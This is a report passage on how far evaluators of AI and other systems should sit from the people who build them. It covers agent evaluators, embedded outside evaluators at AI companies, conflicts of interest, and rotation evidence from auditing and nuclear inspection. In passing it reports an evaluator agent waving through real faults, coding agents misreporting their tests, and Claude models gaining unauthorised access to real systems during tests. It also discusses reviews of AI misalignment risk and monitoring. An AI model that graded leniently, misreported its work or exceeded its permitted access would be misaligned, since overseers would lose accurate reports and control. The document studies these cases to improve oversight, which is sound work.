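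In every synonym test, the researchers altered only the judge's own answer. A developer comparing several models would probably want to treat every answer alike, and Mahbub and Feng haven't tested that. Rewriting is also risky when the wording is part of what the judge should assess, as in a contract or a safety warning, because the judge would review a different text from the one people will use.

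## Placing evaluators inside or outside the building team

An organisation can reduce an evaluator's involvement in building a system by moving the evaluation to a separate agent, a separate team or an outside body. Evaluators farther from the builders are less likely to adopt their assumptions, but they usually know less about how the system was built. An outside body also depends on the builders' employer for access.

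### A separate agent

In March 2026, Anthropic described a system in which three Claude agents build a complete application. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, and a generator writes the program. An evaluator then clicks through the running program in a browser, as a user would, and grades its functionality, design and code. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the generator gets detailed criticism and tries again.

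In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time, in sprints. Before each sprint, it proposed what to build and how to check it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. For one sprint on a level editor for a game, they agreed on 27 criteria.

The evaluator becomes slightly involved in building the program when it agrees on the criteria, because it helps decide what counts as finished. If both agents misread the user's request, the program could meet all 27 criteria and still not do what the user asked.

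Using a separate agent didn't make the evaluation strict. In early runs the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tended to test the obvious functions and skip unusual cases. The evaluator hadn't written the program, so self-attribution bias is an unlikely explanation. The engineer who designed the system suggests that language models are lenient towards text written by any language model.

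Anthropic reports that making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The engineer who designed the system still needed several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions before it gave reasonable grades. The engineer tuned the evaluator to match their own judgement, so it may miss whatever they miss. Even after the changes, it missed faults in features that took many clicks to reach.

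Anthropic compared the three-agent system with a single agent by asking each for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system's game worked, but cost over 20 times as much to produce. Each was run only once, and the three-agent system also had a planner and ten sprints, so the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed.

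The faults the evaluator reported are better evidence. In a later run, the agents built a music production program in about four hours, for $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The generator had left both features unfinished.

By then the engineer had moved to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and dropped the sprints. The evaluator was no longer worth running on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still caught faults on tasks near the limit of the model's ability.

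The cost of finding each failure explains much of this. Suppose a check costs $10 and catches half of all faulty programs. If the generator fails on 40 of 100 programs, checking all 100 costs $1,000 and catches 20 failures, or $50 for each. If it fails on only 2, the same checks catch one failure for $1,000. That may be too much for a game but cheap for software that controls a medical device.

An evaluator running on the same model might also struggle near that limit, as the reviewers of the SWE-bench Pro patches did. Anthropic's evaluator probably had an easier job because it used the running program, and noticing that a button does nothing takes less skill than predicting the fault from the code. But Claude can't hear, so the evaluator's feedback on the music was less useful.

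### A separate team

Among people, a separate evaluator may still report to the same manager as the builders or need money from the builders' budget. IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for checking systems and software, therefore divides independence into three kinds:

- **Technical:** the evaluators took no part in development, and they form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system should solve it.
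- **Managerial:** the evaluators answer to a different organisation from the developers, choose what to test, and report their findings without needing the developers' approval.
- **Financial:** an organisation other than the developer controls the evaluators' budget, so the developer can't stop a test by moving the money elsewhere.

Technical independence addresses involvement most directly. An evaluator with a separate manager and budget could still adopt the programmer's reading of the online shop's delivery rule, and would then approve the same wrong totals. Managerial and financial independence matter more once the evaluator has found a fault that someone doesn't want to hear about.

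The standard also describes arrangements that give up some independence for speed. In its "integrated" form, evaluators from another organisation work closely with the developers to get findings to them quickly, but lose some technical independence. Its "embedded" evaluators are the least independent, because they are the developer's own staff, work beside the builders and attend the same reviews. In AI, an "embedded" evaluator instead belongs to an outside organisation and works inside the company. Either kind of embedded evaluator can pick up the builders' assumptions by sitting in their meetings.

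Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard from A to D according to how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could stay in control. The rating determines how independent the people who carry out each check must be.

| Level | Who carries out the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is advisable but optional. If it takes place, someone other than the author does it |
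| I1 | Someone other than the author must do it |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

For an overall safety assessment, the standard sets no level for hazards rated A, I0 for B, I2 for C and I3 for D. It requires I3 for every review of the hazard ratings. This is sensible because an engineer who rated a serious hazard as minor would otherwise also weaken the later checks that might reveal the mistake.

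The step from I1 to I2 is consistent with the hiring experiment by Angelovski and colleagues, in which employees adopted their manager's preference for a colleague. An engineer on the same team may likewise adopt a manager's preference for a design. But the experiment had no evaluators with a different manager, so it doesn't measure how much I2 would help. Neither standard estimates how much each kind or level of independence lowers the miss rate.

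A team with its own manager can also share its company's beliefs about where problems might be. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident.

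An outsider's request for data exposed the gap before the outsider had judged anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The episode doesn't show that outsiders make fewer mistakes, because an outside partner had built all the tests involved, and a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet.

### Outside evaluators with a desk inside

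Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation company, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests can't catch failures that arise earlier, when only the developer's staff are using the model. They also reveal little about the developer's own precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but a test of the final model can't show what an earlier version did on the developer's computers.

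In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The heads of several other AI companies also called for embedded evaluators. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked for at least these conditions:

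- The AI company doesn't own or govern the evaluating organisation, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings.
- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they can make their disagreements public.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may remove sensitive details only for a limited time.
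- The company can't punish evaluators for unwelcome conclusions, and their funding continues if they reach one.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The last condition would give outsiders much of the builders' knowledge. The others are meant to stop the company from using that access to control the outsiders. The signatories describe embedding as an addition to other outside scrutiny, which should continue.

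The letter gives the Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, as an example of suitable terms. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from December 2025, and Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. Its main conditions, as summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), are that evaluators have at least open-ended access to question the model, enough computing power to explore the answers, enough time, and control over their methods and how their results are presented. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions.

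Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computers, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. In one international exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. An embedded evaluator could likewise choose good tests that only the company can run.

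The promises have taken different forms in practice. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with work computers and office space (Akinai, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six People at METR Employee-Level Access*, in Japanese). Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

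### Access without publishable evidence

An evaluator may see convincing evidence but be unable to show it to anyone else. METR's work at Anthropic shows the importance of the distinction in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

METR staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

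Readers therefore have to take part of the argument on trust. The estimate needs careful checking, too, because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the test scores (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, which is an improvement on a report that doesn't disclose its gaps, but they still can't check the missing evidence.

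The Forum's letter might not have prevented these redactions. The letter allows companies to protect intellectual property for a limited time, and research methods that could help a competitor would probably qualify. The time limit would help more, because other researchers could eventually examine the evidence.

A company can also restrict evaluators before they write anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, discusses rules on storing and reviewing evaluators' notes. Some control protects sensitive information, but too much can undermine the evaluators' independence. The paper's summary on GovAI's website recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

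Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that evaluators are ready to audit AI companies. An auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to test it. Companies rarely make structured claims about safety, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial solution, in which developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. This would make disagreements clearer, but it wouldn't supply the missing methods.

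### Agreeing with the company for different reasons

METR's October 2026 review of another part of Anthropic's work shows why the evidence behind a verdict matters. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, was low as of July.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's precautions would probably prevent much of the possible harm. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is hardly an outside reviewer because the assessment is about Claude models.

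In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but they based this mostly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

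A record of only the verdicts would show the company and an outsider agreeing, but their arguments lead to different predictions. If the risk is low because the model's ability is limited, the conclusion may fail with the next, more capable model, whereas it could hold for longer if safeguards keep the risk low.

The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that appeared only in that version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. This one case doesn't show what would have happened if they had judged the risk to be high.

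In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold.

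These reviews show that an outsider's disagreement can be useful even when it doesn't reverse the conclusion, though they don't establish whether METR or Anthropic was right. An organisation that asks its evaluators only for a pass or a fail would miss such disagreements.

### Money, jobs and future access

An evaluator who had no part in building a system may still have reasons to please the company that built it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members are too close to the AI industry to provide independent oversight. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less.

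After that post, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. He was not reassured. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, identifies several gaps:

- AEF-1 includes a question about whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time as they evaluate it, but not about recent jobs or pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous four years as relevant.
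- AEF-1 bars the company from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. A competitor's shareholding only requires disclosure.
- A company can decline to invite an evaluator back. The wish to keep future access could therefore influence the current assessment.

One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". METR disclosed the talks in its own report. Disclosure lets readers discount the result, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's reason to be lenient.

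Another example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Most of these examples involve what accountants call a self-interest threat, but in one the concern is closer to the evaluator's earlier involvement. A researcher advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people, and OpenAI listed him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later helped write an outside evaluation that included GPT-4o. Even if he had no financial interest left, he might have carried over assumptions from the earlier work.

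Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Disclosing these ties lets critics make this argument, but it doesn't make METR more socially distant from the companies.

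An experiment on pollution audits in India shows how strongly money can affect evaluators who built nothing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories in Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers moved about half the factories, selected at random, to a system with several changes:

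1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians measured some of the pollution again to check the reports.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors wrongly reported in 29% of audits that a factory's particle emissions were within the legal limit. A new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, and the factories also cut their pollution. The auditors had no design of their own to defend, so involvement in building what they audited can't explain the false reports under the usual system.

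The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the fee, because random assignment and repeat measurements began at the same time. The auditors' problem may also have been dishonesty more than poor judgement. Some probably knew that their figures were wrong, or hadn't taken proper measurements. By contrast, a language model reviewing its own patch has no fee to protect but may fail to see the fault.

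An evaluator who is paid independently may therefore still share the builders' assumptions, and one who had no part in the project may want the company's next contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool money in a fund seeded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An evaluator's income would then depend less on the company being evaluated. But companies could still choose evaluators they expected to be lenient unless someone else made the assignments, as in Gujarat.

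METR's embedded work shows that an evaluator can depend on a developer for more than fees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. METR still needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

### What insiders can do better

Insiders know where to look, because they remember the unclear requirements and the skipped tests. An outsider with access to all the files may not know which ones matter, so the Forum asks in its letter for private conversations as well as documents.

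Internal evaluators can also work faster. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. An internal team can test each version during training and ask the builders to change it the same day. Even the quarterly reports GovAI recommends would be too slow for this, although embedded evaluators could raise urgent concerns sooner.

Insiders may also find it easier to get the company to act, because they work with the people who can change the system or delay its release. Outsiders' findings often have no visible effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports from governments, universities and independent evaluators. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Companies may have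 fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so 86% is an upper limit on the share they ignored. Companies seldom publish internal findings, so there is no matching figure to show whether insiders generally have more influence.

The case for insiders is therefore strongest for finding and fixing faults, while outsiders have the stronger case for deciding whether a fault is serious enough to stop a release. A company can have builders list the weak points they know about, run early tests and explain how the system works. Evaluators with a separate manager and budget can then choose further tests from the original requirements and judge how serious the results are. They also need the original records, because builders may leave embarrassing weaknesses off their list, just as some of the coding agents in *AgentLens* misreported their tests.

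For low-risk software, a separate agent that runs the program may be enough. An outside body makes more sense when a failure could harm people who have no say in the company's decisions, because those people can't easily check the company's internal evaluators.

The table compares the six main positions. Its entries are inferences from the causes of missed failures, since none of this research compares how often evaluators in all six positions miss the same faults.

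| Position | What the evaluator can see | Causes of misses it removes or weakens | What can still cause misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder reviewing in the same session | The work and the conversation that produced it | None | All the causes in this report |
| Separate agent on the same model | The work, the agreed criteria and often the running program | Self-attribution bias | Self-preference and correlated errors |
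| Colleague on the same team | The work and most of the team's discussions | Defending one's own decisions, in part | The team's assumptions and the manager's preferences |
| Separate team with its own manager and budget | Internal systems and records, if the company allows it | Defending one's own decisions, pressure from the builders' manager, and shared assumptions if the team works from the requirements | The company's interests and beliefs |
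| Outside body testing a finished model | Mainly the model's answers | Defending the company's decisions and, in part, sharing its assumptions | Failures during development, and dependence on fees or future access |
| Embedded evaluator from an outside body | Internal systems, records and staff, within the agreed terms | The same causes as for other outside bodies, plus blindness to failures during development | Assumptions picked up from staff, and the company's control over access and publication |

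## When evaluators should join, judge and be replaced

An outside evaluator who attends design meetings in the second week of a project and suggests how to store the data has become one of the builders by the tenth. But if she stays away, the team may build on a faulty design for eight more weeks before any outsider notices the fault.

An evaluator who joins early learns how the system works and can stop a fault while it is still easy to fix. But she also shares in the decisions, and she may pick up the builders' preferences in meetings even if she says nothing.

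An organisation can set separate dates for fixing the pass criteria, recording the evaluator's first verdict, and handing over to someone new. Most of the research is about new people taking over.

### Fixing the pass criteria before building

Builders who have seen their results can choose a standard that the system already meets. A team that hoped for 95% accuracy and got 91% may decide that 90% was always enough. Writing down and dating the criteria before testing doesn't prevent this, but it lets others see that the standard changed.

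The evidence for setting criteria early is indirect. The developers of NEMO, the one data analysis method that held up on another team's test, had settled most of their own test in advance. In another study, language models wrote weaker tests after reading faulty code. Neither study compared projects that set their criteria early with projects that set them late.

Early criteria can also be wrong, because builders learn about the problem as they work. A team that could never change them might have to build something useless. A reasonable compromise is to allow changes, but have someone who hasn't seen the results approve each one and record the reason.

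An evaluator who negotiates the criteria with the builders, as Anthropic's evaluator agent did before each sprint, may start to interpret the request as they do. The evaluator can reduce this risk by independently writing some tests from the original request.

### Recording a verdict before meeting the builders

Builders can correct an evaluator's misunderstandings, but they can also explain a fault away before she has decided how serious it is. If she records a verdict before meeting the builders, readers can later see what changed and why.

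Suppose an evaluator reports 12 faults, then withdraws five after meeting the builders. For three of them, the builders showed her a log proving that she had set up the test wrongly. For the other two, they said that no real user would do such a thing. Readers who see her verdicts from before and after the meeting can accept the first three withdrawals and question the other two, but readers who get only the final report see seven faults and don't know that she withdrew any.

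The evidence for this step is indirect and comes from related practices and experiments. In clinical trials, members of an adjudication committee often classify a patient independently before they discuss the case. Language models can also overreact to objections, as Gemma did, which is another reason to keep the first verdict.

A written verdict could also make the evaluator stubborn, because she now has her own decision to defend. Recording the evidence for each fault and how sure she is of it might make it easier for her to change her mind. A colleague who has seen neither side's conclusion could settle the disputed faults.

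### Replacing the person who decides whether to continue

Staw and Jerry Ross recommended in 1987 that organisations either replace managers partway through a project or have some people make the first decision and others make the later ones. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested this advice on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience.

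Participants imagined that they ran a division of their own firm. The division had set aside $100,000 to win a customer and had spent $60,000 of it, but the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. Continuing was the worse choice because it would lose $80,000 on average, compared with $60,000 for stopping.

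Half the participants read that they had approved the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. The researchers also varied how harsh the feedback was. Some participants read that the result was a possible disaster and that poor judgement was to blame, while others read a softened version with praise for the judgement behind the decision.

| Feedback | Continued after approving the spending themselves | Continued after inheriting the decision |
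|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 9 of 29 (31%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Softened | 21 of 31 (68%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |

After softened feedback, newcomers were much less likely than the people who had approved the spending to keep spending despite poor results. After harsh feedback, newcomers were more likely to continue, although that difference could be due to chance. Across both kinds of feedback, 50% of the people who had approved the spending continued, compared with 45% of the newcomers.

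Barton and colleagues concluded that a company may do better to keep the original managers and present disappointing results harshly. This is risky advice for a project that depends on builders reporting faults. Staw and Ross had warned that people filter bad news as it moves up an organisation, and blame gives them another reason to do so. Barton's experiment couldn't show this effect because every participant received accurate information.

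The experiment changed the wording of the choice along with the feedback. Participants who got harsh feedback could "accept a loss of $60,000", while the others could "save the remaining $40,000", so either the blame or the wording may have caused the difference. Participants also only imagined having made the first decision, which probably creates less attachment than months of work on a real design.

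Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) returned to the question with two experiments in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* FORRT classes the outcome as mixed and notes that the first experiment found no evidence of "temporal stability". This may mean that any benefit from a change of responsibility didn't last. That would make sense, because a replacement is already responsible for their first decision when they make the second.

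The choice of replacement matters too. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that newcomers who preferred the existing course of action reinvested about as much as the people who had started it. Once the researchers took preferences into account, responsibility for the original decision made no further difference. Replacing a project's leader with a known supporter of the same design would therefore achieve little. A company could ask possible replacements which option they would have chosen before telling them what the team chose.

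Newcomers can also give up too soon. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* found in experiments that people were more likely to abandon a course of action prematurely when they were not responsible for the earlier decision and had no preference for it. Even so, being responsible for the earlier decision made people's decisions worse overall.

There is only weak evidence that a company can avoid replacing people by making managers answerable for how they reach decisions. *Deescalation strategies*, an early comparison of ways to reduce commitment, supported holding people accountable, but a 2021 replication failed to find the original effects. The researchers copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability.

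### New bank managers and old loans

A bank that doubts a borrower will repay sets money aside as a provision, which lowers its profits. If it gives up on repayment, it writes the loan off. By doing either, the bank admits that the loan was probably a mistake. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions and write-offs, as one would expect if new managers are more willing to admit that old loans have failed. Provisions and write-offs didn't predict turnover, which counts against the alternative explanation that banks were dismissing executives who had made bad loans.

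Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* addresses that objection more directly by studying Indian banks whose chief executives leave at a fixed retirement age, however well the bank is doing. The new chief executives also set aside more money for future defaults and reduced lending.

This is the best evidence that replacement changes decisions in real organisations, but it doesn't show that the new managers judged the loans more accurately. A new manager can blame early losses on a predecessor and will look better later if the bad news is already out. Share prices fell after the Indian banks changed executives, perhaps because investors learned the truth about the loans or because they thought the new executives were too cautious.

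A new evaluator of an AI system may have an incentive to report a long list of faults at the start. Her first report could reveal problems well but rank them poorly, which is a reason to let her revise it after hearing from the builders.

The prospect of being replaced can also change how people behave. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that changing the lender in charge of a loan, or monitoring lenders more closely, reduced escalation of commitment. But some lenders avoided the intervention by not downgrading a risky borrower, and then increased their commitment to that borrower. A project leader who would lose the project for reporting trouble has a similar reason to stay quiet. Setting the handover date in advance removes that reason, because the handover happens whatever the leader reports.

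### Auditors who return to the same factory

Even an evaluator who had no part in building what she evaluates may become less alert to problems in a place she knows. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 factory inspections that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. Its auditors inspected 5,819 factories in 66 countries, looking for violations such as child labour, excessive hours and locked emergency exits.

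Audit teams recorded 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5, when at least one member had audited the factory before. The analysis compared each factory with itself over time and adjusted for the general decline in violations from one audit to the next. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to a factory when conditions there were better.

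Nobody knows how many violations each factory had. Returning auditors may have concentrated on the problems they had found last time, or become friendly with the managers. But some of the violations they didn't report may have been trivial ones that they rightly ignored because they knew the factory.

General experience had the opposite effect. The paper's figures imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the auditing company would record roughly 20% more violations than a team whose longest-serving member had one. Training also helped. Replacing an expert who knows the factory with a beginner who doesn't would therefore probably reduce the number of violations found. Two equally experienced auditors could swap factories instead.

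Familiarity also mattered less in these audits than who paid for them. Teams recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did.

### Rotating the partner in charge of an audit

American law allows the same partner to lead a company's financial audit for at most five years. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied the effects of this rotation between 2008 and 2014. They found, on average, no decline in audit quality as a partner's time with a client increased, and little benefit from a successor's fresh look. CFO Dive reports that the study covered 2,385 mandatory rotations.

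After an audit partner rotation, auditors worked more hours while fees fell. Both changes later reversed. The extra hours roughly measure the knowledge a new partner has to rebuild, and the lower fees suggest that clients didn't pay for the extra time.

A separate study by Whited, Kuang and colleagues also found no material improvement, and some evidence that serious misstatements were more likely in the first year or years after a rotation. CPA Practice Advisor quotes the researchers' warning that the sample was limited and misstatements were rare.

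A fresh look may still be useful despite these results. Companies in the larger study announced more restatements, which are corrections to earlier accounts, in the two years after a rotation, as would be expected if new partners were finding old mistakes. Familiarity might also do harm only after more than five years, in which case the legal limit already prevents it.

A new partner also works at the same firm, often with much of the same team. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to change firms. Misstatements at those companies came to light faster than at similar companies that kept their auditors. But the scandal may also have made the new auditors unusually suspicious of Andersen's work.

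In CPA Practice Advisor (2020), Gipper suggests that rotation changes little because firms prepare for it, for example by having the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one. Shadowing preserves knowledge, but it could also pass on the outgoing partner's assumptions before the newcomer has formed a view. The study didn't test this possibility.

### How long a nuclear inspector may stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear sites since 1978. They work there full time, much as embedded evaluators work inside AI companies. The NRC limits how long each inspector stays to keep them from getting too close to the operator, but it has raised the limit three times.

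| Period | Longest normal stay | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 3 years | |
| From 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| Phased in from 1998 | 7 years | Lower relocation costs |
| Approved in 2025 | 10 years | Trouble filling posts |

Callan (1997) describes the early history in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, and says that the five-year limit appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective, but gives no measurement. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, records the latest extension and orders a later assessment of its effect on recruitment and retention. None of these changes followed a finding about how many faults inspectors miss after three, five or seven years, so an AI company can't use them to decide how long an evaluator should stay.

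In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) supported the extension because requiring inspectors to rotate at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill. In 1983, Congress's auditors had advised the NRC to encourage moves without requiring them, in *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors*.

An employer may lose knowledge when people leave, even without a rotation rule. Callan reports that 22.3% of resident inspectors left the programme in 1997, up from 11.0% in 1994. Junior inspectors had spent an average of 1.36 years at their current site. The average would be 2.5 years if every inspector stayed the full five years and their start dates were evenly spread. Where people leave this quickly, a maximum stay does little to protect objectivity, and a minimum stay, such as the three years the NRC set, may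 be more useful.

The NRC also takes smaller steps to keep inspectors' views fresh. Under its *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), which covers certain nuclear fuel facilities, inspectors spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. A new inspector typically overlaps with the one they are replacing for about three months, and inspectors don't normally return to a facility they have left. An evaluator embedded at an AI company could likewise spend a week each year assessing another company's systems, if both companies agreed.

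### A proposed schedule for a twelve-week project

The following schedule is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. In this example, a company wants an AI agent that compares suppliers' bills with its orders and pays those that match. Two builders write the agent using a coding model, and an adviser helps them with the design. An evaluator with a different manager stays away from the project until week ten. The head of accounts, who requested the agent, answers questions about what it should do.

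| Week | What happens | What the evaluator sees | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The head of accounts and the adviser write the pass criteria and a rule for stopping the project | Nothing | Indirect evidence for early criteria, inference for the stopping rule |
| 2 to 9 | The builders work with the adviser, and models review code changes in fresh sessions | Nothing | Mixed evidence for fresh sessions, inference for the adviser's role |
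| 6 | The head of accounts applies the stopping rule | Nothing | Inference |
| 10 | The evaluator writes and runs her own tests, then records a first verdict | The original request, the criteria and the running agent | Mixed evidence for using a newcomer, inference for the first verdict |
| 11 | The evaluator meets the builders and the adviser, and the builders fix faults | The code, test records, model reviews and the builders' list of weak points | Inference |
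| 12 | The evaluator tests the agent on new bills and gives the final verdict | Everything | Inference |

Each model reviewer receives the code change and the criteria, but not the conversation that produced the change. The builders start a new session for every review, because a second review in the original session scored lowest in Song's experiment. Some reviews come from another company's model, which may find different errors. The builders must answer each complaint, but a favourable review doesn't count towards release.

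The stopping rule might be to end the project if the agent handles fewer than 70% of sample bills correctly by the end of week six. The people who set that figure have no results to defend yet. Using such a rule is cheaper than bringing in a new manager halfway through, but a good project with a slow start could fail the test.

To be released, the agent must hold back at least 198 of 200 bills that don't match their orders. It must also pay at least 95% of matching bills, so that it can't pass by refusing to pay anyone. In week ten, the evaluator writes her tests from the original request before she opens the agent. The agent holds back only 190 of her 200 faulty bills, and she records a fail.

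In week eleven, the builders tell her that four of the ten missed bills were scans too blurred for a person to read. She checks, agrees and replaces them with clear copies, which the agent handles correctly. The other six were credit notes, which reduce what the company owes. The builders and the adviser had assumed that the request didn't cover these. The criteria didn't mention credit notes either, so the model reviewers had no basis for flagging the omission. The head of accounts confirms that the agent should handle them, so all six still count as misses.

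Without the builders' help, the evaluator would have blamed the agent for four faulty scans. If she had attended the design meetings, she might have shared their assumption about credit notes and never tested one.

The builders then correct the agent, and the evaluator tests it on bills that neither they nor the coding model has seen. It holds back 199 of 200 faulty bills and pays 97% of the matching ones, so she passes it. With her final verdict, she decides whether the company releases the agent. The builders and the adviser can give evidence but have no vote. Her first verdict stays in the report, and she can withdraw a fault only if a document or a test result supports it, not on a builder's assurance alone.

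The schedule's main weakness is that two weeks may be too short to repair a serious design fault. If the evaluator finds one, the company should postpone the release. The research gives no reason to prefer week ten to week eight, and an earlier date makes sense if mistakes would be hard to reverse. The company could also pay another outsider to review the design in week three, as long as that person has no part in the final verdict.

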